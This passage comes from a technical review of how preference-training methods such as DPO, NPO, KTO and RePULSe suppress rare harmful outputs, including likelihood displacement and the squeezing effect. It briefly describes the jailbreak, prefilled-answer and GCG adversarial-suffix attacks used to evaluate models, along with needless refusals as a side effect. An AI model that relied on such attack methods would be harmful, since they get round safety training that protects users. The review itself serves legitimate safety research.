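Wang and colleagues examined at what stage of training negative examples matter. The DPO gradient has a positive part, which raises the chosen response, and a negative part, which lowers the rejected one. They calculated at intervals whether each part was moving the model towards or away from the answers it would give at the end of training.

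For questions unlike those in the training data, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative part moved it away from them. Later, these effects reversed. For new questions similar to the training data, the movement towards the final answers came mainly from the positive part throughout training.

When one part of DPO training moves the model away from its final answers, it could be hindering training or keeping the other part from going too far. To find out which, the researchers removed each part during the phase when it had this effect. In one experiment, they removed the negative part from the start, training the supervised model with only the positive part for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia-2.8B and up to 120 with Qwen3-1.7B. In the other, they removed the positive part partway through DPO, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for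 Qwen, and continued with only the negative part. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, which suggests that each part was useful even while it moved the model away from its final answers.

Their own improved method complicates that conclusion. *Controlled DPO* gives all the weight to the positive part at first, then gradually shifts it to the negative part:

loss = 2(1 − λ) × positive part + 2λ × negative part

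λ rises from 0 to 1 over a chosen period, and λ = ½ gives ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule kept λ at 0 until step 100 and reached 1 at step 200. So it left out the negative examples for almost as long as the early experiment had, and used only negatives at the end.

Even so, controlled DPO beat ordinary DPO on all three models tested. Qwen3-1.7B reached win rates of 83.6% to 87.9% with alternative schedules, compared with 72.1% with ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B reached 69.5% to 77.5%, compared with 67.1%. Training without negative examples early on can therefore lower the win rate at that point without harming the final model, as long as the negatives come later.

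The same researchers also tried weakening the negative part of PPO and GRPO, in some cases only slightly, and again reported improvements. With Qwen3-1.7B, the chosen PPO schedule reduced the negative part by at most 1%, and only half of the time. In one GRPO experiment, the maximum reduction was 0.1%. Although each comparison used three training runs, chance and the selection of settings are more likely explanations than a real effect from such small changes.

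All these results concern general chat quality, tool use or mathematics. They show that the value of a negative example can depend on when it is used during training, but no one has tested whether the best schedule for chat is also best for preventing harm.

### Training on harmful responses alone

Developers often have many examples of harmful output from red-teaming and user complaints, but few good answers to the same prompts, because someone has to write those. Researchers have therefore tried training on the negative examples alone.

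The simplest way is to minimise the log-probability of each harmful response:

loss = log π(harmful)

This is called *gradient ascent* because it reverses the usual training objective. Unlike DPO, it doesn't weaken as the response becomes less likely. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps lowering the probability of text that the model already almost never writes. Wang and colleagues note that this can make training unstable and ruin the model.

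Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, added two terms to keep gradient ascent under control:

loss = a × log π(harmful) − b × log π(random answer) + c × KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts

The second term trains the model to answer the harmful prompt with unrelated text, and the third trains it to preserve its behaviour on other prompts. "Large Language Model Unlearning" reports better alignment than RLHF with about 2% of RLHF's computing time, even though the method used only negative examples.

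That result depends on how success is measured. The method trains the model to avoid harmful answers, not to write good refusals, so the model often responds to a harmful prompt with nonsense or blank space. Such a reply passes a harmfulness test, but a user who asks a borderline question about medicines gets neither help nor an explanation. RLHF has the harder task of producing an answer that people prefer. The KL term protects general ability only as far as the ordinary prompts used to compute it represent what users will ask.

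*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) solves the problem of the endless push by borrowing DPO's loss and leaving out the chosen response:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β log(π(harmful)/π₀(harmful)))

The penalty on each harmful response is weighted by 2σ(β log(π/π₀)), which starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the response less likely than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.24 once the response's log-probability has dropped by 20, and to 0.013 after a drop of 50.

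NPO's weight depends only on the probability of the harmful response. In the bleach-and-ammonia example, NPO would keep penalising "Yes." at full strength until the probability of "Yes." fell, however likely the warning became. Because the weight depends on the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, a response that is rare under the reference model starts with the same weight as a common one, as in DPO.

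*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPO and showed that it drifts towards collapse far more slowly than gradient ascent. The paper tested NPO on removing a model's knowledge of invented authors. NPO-based methods could make the model forget half or more of the training data and remain usable, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. These results compare NPO with other unlearning methods, so they don't establish how it would compare with RLHF on harmful answers.

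NPO still doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Wang and colleagues trained small Llama models with NPO alone and found that its updates gradually lost their alignment with the model's final answers. They suggest that longer training might make the model unstable. Developers often add a term that preserves ordinary behaviour, as Yao, Xu and Liu did.

PMPO, described in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024), is another method that can train on rejected samples alone, but it needed a stronger KL penalty to do so. It can also train on accepted samples alone or on both kinds. It raises the log-probability of accepted samples, lowers that of rejected ones and adds a KL penalty with coefficient β. The paper's usual settings were β = 0 (no penalty) for accepted samples alone, 0.5 for both and 2 for rejected samples alone.

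A short calculation suggests why, and what happens when the rejected samples are rare. PMPO's penalty uses the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, the reverse of the usual direction in RLHF. Suppose the samples come from the reference model and a fraction ρ of them are rejected. With rejected samples alone, the total coefficient on a rejected response's log-probability is then

π₀(y) × (β − 1/ρ)

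If half the samples are rejected, 1/ρ is 2, so β = 2 exactly balances the push. If one in 100 is rejected, 1/ρ is 100, and the penalty at β = 2 can't balance it. The objective then keeps improving as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, which is the same flaw as in gradient ascent. This happens because averaging over the rejected samples gives each one more influence when there are fewer of them. A value of β that works when half the samples are bad may therefore be unstable when few are.

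*Distributional dispreference optimisation* (D²O) fills the gap left by the missing chosen response with the model's own output. For each harmful response, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, sample several other responses and use their average in a DPO-style loss:

loss = −log σ(average of β log(π/π₀) over the model's samples − α log(π(harmful)/π₀(harmful)))

The coefficient α controls how strongly the loss pushes the model away from the harmful response. Averaging over several samples makes the loss less sensitive to any one poor sample. The paper reports that its method produces less harmful answers than the baselines do, including DPO, with comparable quality.

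D²O needs extra computation to generate samples, and most of them must be better than the harmful response. If a jailbreak makes nearly every sample harmful, the loss lowers the probability of one harmful answer while raising the probability of others. When harmful samples are rare, the model's own responses are nearly all suitable and easy to collect, but the harmful responses that D²O also needs are scarce. D²O takes these from a dataset and cannot search for them, whereas RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues, can.

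### Unpaired labels and unequal counts

Many products collect feedback as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed *KTO* for such data, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. Let s be log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the change in a response's log-probability since training began, and let z be an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The losses are

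good response: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(s − z))]

bad response: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − s))]

Training raises s for good responses and lowers it for bad ones, relative to z. Developers can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. The paper recommends giving the two groups roughly equal total weight. With 10,000 good responses and 100 harmful ones, each harmful response would get about 100 times the weight of a good one.

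KTO matched DPO even after researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. The experiment made good examples scarce, which is the opposite of having few harmful ones, although people often take the result as evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance.

Reweighting also adds no examples of new kinds of harm. Even if a hundred harmful responses each get a weight of 100, the model may learn only to avoid their exact wording. Reweighting makes the updates uneven too. With 64 responses per batch, just over half of the batches will include no harmful response, and the rest will have one or more with a very large weight.

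The strength of each KTO update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when s equals z and shrinks as s moves away from z in either direction. With β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.25 to 0.007 when s is 50 above or below z. A harmful response that far below z needs no further penalty, but one that far above z still needs a strong one. Making only small updates in extreme cases protects the model from mislabelled examples, which is useful when user feedback is noisy. However, it also means that KTO may fail to correct a harmful response that other training has made much more likely.

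Replacing DPO with KTO can improve a model's general ability. When the researchers made this change in training a Zephyr model, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 13.5 points higher. Like the other results on general benchmarks, this score doesn't measure how well KTO suppresses harm.

### Teaching refusal and suppressing harm separately

DPO uses a single margin for two aims, making a refusal more likely and making a harmful answer less likely. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives each aim its own term:

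loss = −log π(refusal | prompt + start of the harmful answer) + NPO loss on the harmful answer

For the first term, the training data include the opening of a harmful answer, and the model learns to stop there and refuse. This addresses the attack in which a user writes the beginning of the model's reply. Such training might also violate the conditions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, regardless of how the probability of the refusal changes. Another version gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. The paper reports that its models resisted attacks better than DPO-trained ones, including attacks that supplied the start of the answer, added adversarial text to the prompt, or spread the request over several turns.

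A model that learns to stop partway through a harmful answer may also start abandoning harmless ones, for example when a chemistry student's question resembles a dangerous request. Evaluators therefore have to weigh the model's resistance to attacks against its rate of needless refusals. The method also needs harmful answers for both the openings and the NPO term. If few are available, it has to rely on generalisation, as DPO does.

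## Experiments in which DPO makes safe responses less likely

DPO can widen the margin of every pair in its dataset and still make the chosen responses less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss. The probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses. The displacement is *benign* if these are as good as the chosen one, such as a refusal in different words, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

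### Training "No" over "Never"

The simplest experiment used Persona, a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with in a single token. Razin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned three models on the tokens they had picked as chosen answers. They then ran DPO ten times, each time on a different randomly selected prompt with one chosen token and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, for five of the combinations.

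| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mainly to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. For example, models trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

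Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on a single example, and also in models trained without the fine-tuning. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

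Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two responses to each from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

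After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because nothing in the experiment rewarded helpfulness over refusal.

Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO penalises one of the refusals in such a pair, much as it penalised "Never" in the Persona experiment. Breaking ties at random led to similar results, so the reward model's choices between refusals did not cause the fall in refusal rates. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals, as they had on the full dataset.

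Few pairs can have contained both a refusal and a non-refusal. If Llama's sampled responses had the same 74.4% refusal rate and at least 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, at most 9% contained one of each.

As harmful responses become rarer, an even smaller share of pairs contains one safe and one harmful response. A developer who samples pairs from an already safe model, ranks them by quality and runs DPO is therefore training almost entirely on pairs of two safe responses, like the pairs of refusals that lowered refusal rates here.

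Training on pairs of safe responses doesn't always make a model less safe. Xu and colleagues' last two rounds of iterative DPO probably used almost only such pairs, yet the safety rate didn't fall. They ranked responses with a learned reward model, which may have made the differences between preferred and rejected responses more consistent. Llama and Gemma also started with a substantial tendency to comply with harmful requests, unlike a very safe model.

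### Why similar responses fall together

Before writing each token, a language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* h. Each token z in the vocabulary also has its own list, the *unembedding* W_z. The logit of z is the dot product W_z · h.

For a pair of one-token responses, a small DPO update moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. This changes each token's logit in proportion to

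W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, subtracting the rejected token's unembedding from the chosen token's cancels most of what they share, such as a negative meaning. The remaining direction reflects how they differ, and a token with the opposite meaning may match it better than the chosen token does.

A made-up example has three tokens, each with a two-number embedding. The first number represents how negative the token is, and the second how ordinary it is as an answer to a yes-or-no question. "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, so the direction is (4, 2) − (6, −2) = (−2, 4). The table shows the effect of moving h by a tenth of this vector.

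| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (4, 2) | 0 | 85% | 63% |
| Never | (6, −2) | −2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Yes | (−4, 2) | +1.6 | 10% | 37% |

The margin has grown by 2, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now almost four times as likely. A real update also adjusts the unembeddings, which helps the chosen token slightly in this example.

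Longer responses add a second cause. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so lowering the tokens of the rejected response also affects the chosen response, especially where the hidden embeddings are similar. Razin and colleagues derived the size of this effect for very small training steps, treating each hidden embedding as a set of numbers that training can adjust freely. The exact expression contains a coefficient for each pair of positions. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. The result is the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

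CHES = S_chosen · S_rejected − S_chosen · S_chosen

S_chosen is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_rejected is the same sum for the rejected response. The score's first term, the dot product of S_chosen and S_rejected, measures how much the two responses overlap. The second term subtracts the dot product of S_chosen with itself, because training on the chosen response also raises that response's probability. If S_chosen is (3, 1), an S_rejected of (3, 2) gives a score of 11 − 10 = 1, and an S_rejected of (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10. The first pair should cause more displacement.

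To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two general chat datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each. On UltraFeedback, for all three models, subsets with higher scores consistently had larger drops in the likelihood of the chosen responses. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

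The plain score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because the dot products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages. With this change, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs.

### Spillover between pairs

Training on one prompt's pair can also lower the chosen response to another prompt. For one-token responses, and two pairs that have no tokens in common, Razin and colleagues show that the second pair changes the log-probability of the first prompt's chosen token in proportion to

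(h · h′) × [π(rejected′) − π(chosen′)]

Here h and h′ are the hidden embeddings of the two prompts. Both probabilities are for the second pair's tokens as answers to the *first* prompt. The dot product of two prompts' embeddings is almost always positive, so the sign usually depends on the bracket.

Suppose one prompt asks for malware and the preferred answer is "No". Another asks for a soup recipe, and "Sure" is preferred to "Maybe". If the model is more likely to answer the malware request with "Sure" than with "Maybe", training on the recipe pair makes "No" a less likely answer to the malware request and pushes the model towards "Sure". Both pairs are labelled correctly, so checking each one separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

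Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured how training affects responses outside the training data. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and tracked the probability of ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses. During DPO, rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the chosen ones. Safety training relies on this kind of generalisation.

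However, both kinds of rewording became less likely. Training on one response can also affect others that a person would not call similar. Ren and Sutherland found that, in supervised fine-tuning, responses written by ChatGPT strongly affected one another regardless of topic. Penalising a harmful answer could therefore also make safe answers in the same style less likely.

### The squeezing effect

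Nearly all the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely as DPO continued, so other responses must have become more likely. They attribute this to the *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability to whichever response is currently most likely.

Suppose the model chooses between a few responses through a softmax, and training pushes down response r with a step of size s. The logits change as follows:

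z_i increases by s × p_i, for every response i other than r

z_r decreases by s × (1 − p_r)

Among responses other than r, the most probable one always gains probability, and it gains the most. Less probable ones can lose probability even though training didn't target them. The effect is strongest when r is already improbable and one other response is far more probable than the rest.

In the example below, a jailbreak has made one harmful answer the most likely response. A refusal is the second most likely, and a different harmful answer is rare. The step size is 2.

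| Response | Start | Push down the rare harmful answer | Push down the favourite | Full DPO update: raise the refusal, lower the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful favourite | 70% | 87.1% | 45.1% | 27.4% |
| Refusal | 25% | 12.7% | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| Rare harmful answer | 5% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Penalising the rare harmful answer nearly eliminates it, but also halves the refusal's probability and raises the total probability of harm from 75% to 87%. The refusal's probability nearly doubles if the developer instead penalises the answer they would usually get by sampling from the model.

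In a language model, the favourite corresponds to the most probable token at each position. Ren and Sutherland recorded these tokens while feeding the model the chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, DPO raised their total log-probability from −113 to −63. More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, as the theory predicts, because fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer responses.

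The last column of the table shows why the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement. The full DPO update also raises the probability of the refusal, which cancels the boost to the favourite. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simple setting, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen response never loses probability. Ren and Sutherland accept that this cancellation happens when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar, as they can be once two responses have diverged. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) overlooks this disagreement and treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon.

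If a model is already very safe, the squeezing effect should move the lost probability to the model's most likely response, which is safe. Under the embedding explanation, the probability can instead go to any response that matches the embedding difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including a rare harmful one. Neither paper's main experiments test a model whose harmful responses are that rare.

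### Remedies

**Filtering out similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal-training pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Scoring the data requires a single pass through the model and no training.

This remedy suits a dataset with some mixed pairs among many pairs of similar responses. If harmful samples are rare, there may be too few mixed pairs to keep. In the earlier example, 60,000 prompts yielded about 12 mixed pairs. A filter that kept 5% of all pairs would retain 3,000, nearly all with two safe responses.

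**Adding a supervised term.** Several methods add ordinary supervised training on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(chosen)

In the refusal experiment, adding the supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the result depends heavily on α, the weight on that term. The upward push on the chosen response has strength β × σ(−βm) + α, where m is the margin. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part starts at 0.05, a twentieth of the supervised part, and shrinks as the margin grows. Training then becomes mostly imitation, with little to keep the policy near the reference model. If α is too small, the chosen response can still lose probability.

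A related method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue that training can still minimise the DPO-Positive loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without making the chosen response likely.

**Bounding the rejected term.** Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

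π_mix(rejected) = λ π(rejected) + (1 − λ) π₀(rejected)

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, however rare the rejected response becomes. With λ = 0.5, making the rejected response less likely can widen the margin by at most log 2 (0.69), and any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. For a dataset with a single pair, the paper proves that the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) times its reference probability if every step reduces the loss. With many pairs, the total loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the proof doesn't cover every chosen response.

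The paper reports that BDPO outperforms the existing methods. However, the bound also weakens training against harmful responses as they become rarer. Once a harmful response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the mixture reduces the push on its log-probability to about 9% of what it would be in DPO with the same overall weight. A response that started at 10% would still appear once in 100 samples at that point.

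Newer proposals also target the part of the update that lowers the probability of rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the problem to unregulated downward pressure on rejected responses that the model already easily distinguishes from the chosen ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) softens this pressure and reports much less squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* instead changes the optimiser, to stop the negative updates from growing quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

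Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This was meant to make the rejected responses more likely, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down improbable text. They compared this model with one fine-tuned only on the chosen responses, after the same amount of DPO. The first model's win rate against the second rose from 47% before DPO to 69% after four passes with ChatGPT as the judge, and from 47% to 60% with Claude as the judge.

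The stated justification for the method is that both responses in a pair are often reasonable. But in safety data, the rejected response may be instructions for a crime. The developer would first train the model to give those instructions and then rely on DPO to undo that training.

**Sampling fresh pairs.** The squeezing effect is a reason to sample rejected responses from the current model, because a model seldom gives its own samples a low probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest this explains why on-policy DPO works well, but they didn't track how probabilities change during such training. The explanation would fit the gains that Xu and colleagues got from iterative DPO.

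But fresh samples can also be too similar to each other. Llama generated the pairs that reduced its refusal rate, although the researchers didn't draw new ones as training progressed. When Razin and colleagues instead used SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses, which came from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates didn't fall. A developer who samples from an already safe model therefore needs a way to find pairs that differ enough.

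### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the chosen response's probability is often a poor guide to whether training has gone wrong. In the Persona experiment, Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% when the rejected answer was "No", but the notable gains were in other spellings of "yes". Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm model also became less likely to produce the chosen responses, yet its answers scored far better than those of a model trained only on those responses.

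Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in chat models, because DPO is widely and successfully used there. Catastrophic displacement may be more common where few responses are correct, and they suggest it as an explanation for the lower mathematics scores that others have reported after DPO. Their refusal experiment is more surprising, because a dangerous request has many acceptable refusals that could have gained the lost probability.

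Displacement isn't inevitable either. The subsets with low CHES scores are counterexamples to an argument, cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, that DPO always lowers the chosen response's likelihood.

### Policy-gradient methods

PPO and GRPO also push down the probability of some responses, so the softmax calculation applies to them too. Unlike DPO, they penalise only responses the policy has just sampled, which are usually not improbable. A rare harmful sample is an exception because it combines a low probability with a negative advantage, the conditions under which squeezing is strongest. If the model is otherwise safe, its most probable response is a safe one, so the squeezing should mostly do no harm.

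*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO, where the effective learning rate differs from token to token. It proposes a score for each token's influence, meant to identify damaging tokens before the model updates on them. The closest measured parallel is Nguyen and colleagues' finding that spillover between mathematics problems made correct solutions less likely.

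## Experiments with rare harmful outputs

If a policy-gradient method learns about harm mainly from harmful samples, its progress should slow as those samples become rarer. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a model small enough that they could compute its rate of harmful outputs exactly. They then tested a remedy, RePULSe, on larger models.

### A test with exact probabilities

The researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small and old language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list of mostly swear words. Outputs were short enough that the researchers could add up the total probability of a bad one by running the model once for the first token and then once for each of the roughly 50,000 harmless first tokens.

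PPO and RLOO quickly cut the probability of a bad output, then made little further progress. The experiment had no KL penalty to keep the probability from falling, so the levelling-off fits the 1/t decline that the theory predicts. RePULSe kept reducing the probability throughout training and ended with a far lower one. Average reward was almost the same for all the methods, so a developer who tracked only average reward would have missed the difference.

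Without a KL penalty to keep it near the original model, the policy also stopped writing sensible English. Late in training, its typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor". In a second version with a very strong KL penalty (β = 10), the outputs were varied and natural, such as "college professor". RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad outputs than REINFORCE with a harsher reward, at a similar average *return* (the reward minus the KL penalty).

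### How RePULSe finds bad outputs

RePULSe trains a second language model, the *proposal*, to write low-reward responses, and then makes the policy less likely to write them. The proposal's aim is to imitate a target distribution:

target(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(−k × r(y))

This target has the same form as RLHF's optimal policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the reference model. Because the target includes π(y), it favours bad responses that the policy is still fairly likely to give.

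Suppose safe responses to a prompt score 5, harmful ones score −5, and the policy answers harmfully once in 10,000 samples. With k = 1, the target distribution multiplies the odds of harm by e^10, or about 22,000, so 69% of its samples are harmful. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with k between 5 and 30, using smaller values where the rewards had a wider range. With k = 5, almost every sample from the target distribution would be harmful, even if the policy answered harmfully only once in a billion samples.

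Nobody can sample from the target directly, which is why RePULSe needs the proposal. Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposal writes several responses to a prompt.
2. Each response gets a weight proportional to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights for a prompt add up to 1.
3. The proposal trains on the weighted responses to match the target more closely.
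4. The policy lowers the log-probability of those responses in proportion to their weights, multiplied by a coefficient α. It also writes responses of its own and makes an ordinary RLOO update on them.

The training objective heavily penalises the proposal for missing any kind of output that the target often gives. A proposal that found only one type of bad answer would leave the others untouched.

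Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary REINFORCE update on the bad samples, using the samples' average reward as the baseline. This made the policy worse, because nearly all the samples were bad and the update reinforced those that scored above average. RLHF can do the same when every response in a group is harmful. They then switched to gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of every sampled response.

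In the two-response toy case from the theory, an ideal proposal would make learning much faster. A constant push of strength α on the harmful response's log-probability gives approximately dp/dt = −2αp, so p falls exponentially. With α = 0.1, each tenfold cut in p takes a training time of about 12, whereas RLHF with a reward gap of 2 takes about 2,250 to cut p from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Because the weights always add up to 1, each update pushes some response down, even when the proposal has produced nothing harmful. For ordinary prompts, such as a question about the health benefits of water, the proposals in Zhao and colleagues' larger experiments tended to produce nonsense, so the updates discouraged nonsense, which is useful but isn't safety training. Values of α from 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best, while larger ones hurt the average return too much and smaller ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

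### Tests on models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
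| Reward below which an output counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method and setting | 10 | 5 |

The baselines were PPO, RLOO, RLOO with a transformed reward, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from the policy instead of a separate proposal. RePULSe draws two sets of samples per step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so the RePULSe policy received half as many updates as the others.

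Each method produced several models with different settings, and the researchers compared each model's average return with its rate of bad output. In both tests, RePULSe gave a better trade-off where bad outputs were rarest. Its advantage grew when every method made the same number of policy updates. The comparison with the version that had no separate proposal is the most informative, because it shows that the learned search helped, not just the extra penalty.

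The tests provide less evidence about very rare harm than the method's motivation suggests. Zhao and colleagues also scored the models by the average return of their worst outputs. They used the worst 0.01% for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one so that these outputs would score about as low as those they had classed as bad. Bad outputs therefore probably made up about one in 10,000 responses in the first test and three in 1,000 in the second. At those rates, each trained model would have produced about five bad responses in the first test and 30 in the second. The tests would not have detected bad outputs that occurred only once in a million responses.

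The strong KL penalty makes the larger test harder to interpret. With β = 2, the optimum of the standard objective reduces a response's odds relative to one that scores 10 higher by a factor of only e^5, or about 148. Some of the harm left by PPO and RLOO may therefore have come from the penalty rather than from a lack of negative examples. Zhao and colleagues point out that, near that optimum, any method that reduces bad outputs further must lower the average return. They chose strong penalties so that training would nearly converge on a limited budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did far worse than baselines that had twice as many policy updates, although the researchers expect it to overtake them with much longer training.

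The researchers defined a bad output as one that scored below a cut-off on the same reward model that supplied the training signal. They read samples and set the cut-offs low enough that most outputs below them were egregious. But if the reward model overrates a dangerous answer, RePULSe doesn't search for it, and the evaluation doesn't count it.

They also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses to the altered request scored below the cut-off. RePULSe seemed to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten requests. Some successes were also poor examples of harm. In one, the smaller model listed tetracycline, an antibiotic, as a vaccine that alters DNA.

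Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing or scarce in its data, but none of the experiments included DPO, so they didn't measure whether RePULSe does better. They also acknowledge that the search may become harder with a better starting model, because a proposal copied from a policy that almost never produces bad outputs has few of them to learn from.

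### Transforming the reward

A cheaper option is to keep ordinary RLHF and make low scores count for more. The transformed reward in Zhao and colleagues' baseline is

r(y) − c × e^(−k × r(y))

With c = 1 and k = 0.3, the change lowers a safe response's score from 5 to 4.8 and a harmful response's score from −5 to −9.5. It requires no extra samples. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a single prompt, the expected update is the same as RePULSe's would be if it used the policy itself as the proposal.

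But a harsher penalty still acts only when the policy samples a harmful response. In the toy case, widening the gap from 10 to 14.3 cuts the training time needed to reach any given rate by about 30%, but the rate still falls as 1/t. Reward transformations also usually lower average performance, because they change the training objective.

Their preliminary tests suggest a way to get more negative examples from the same responses. The researchers tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every response below a cut-off. A cut-off of −3 reduced outputs scoring below −5 more than a cut-off of −5 did. They suspect this happened through generalisation, since the looser cut-off also penalises many mildly bad responses, which are more common, and making those less likely may have made the worst ones less likely too.

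### Training on the worst few per cent

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average score of the worst fraction f of outcomes. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses score 1 and the other 1% are harmful and score −9. The average is 0.9, but the CVaR at f = 5% is −1, because harmful responses make up a fifth of the worst 5%. Halving the rate of harmful responses raises the average by only 0.05 but raises the CVaR by 1. As long as harmful responses are rarer than f, CVaR gives them 1/f times as much weight as the average does.

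Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied this to RLHF. For each sampled response that scores below a cut-off q, which marks the worst fraction f of the batch, the update is proportional to

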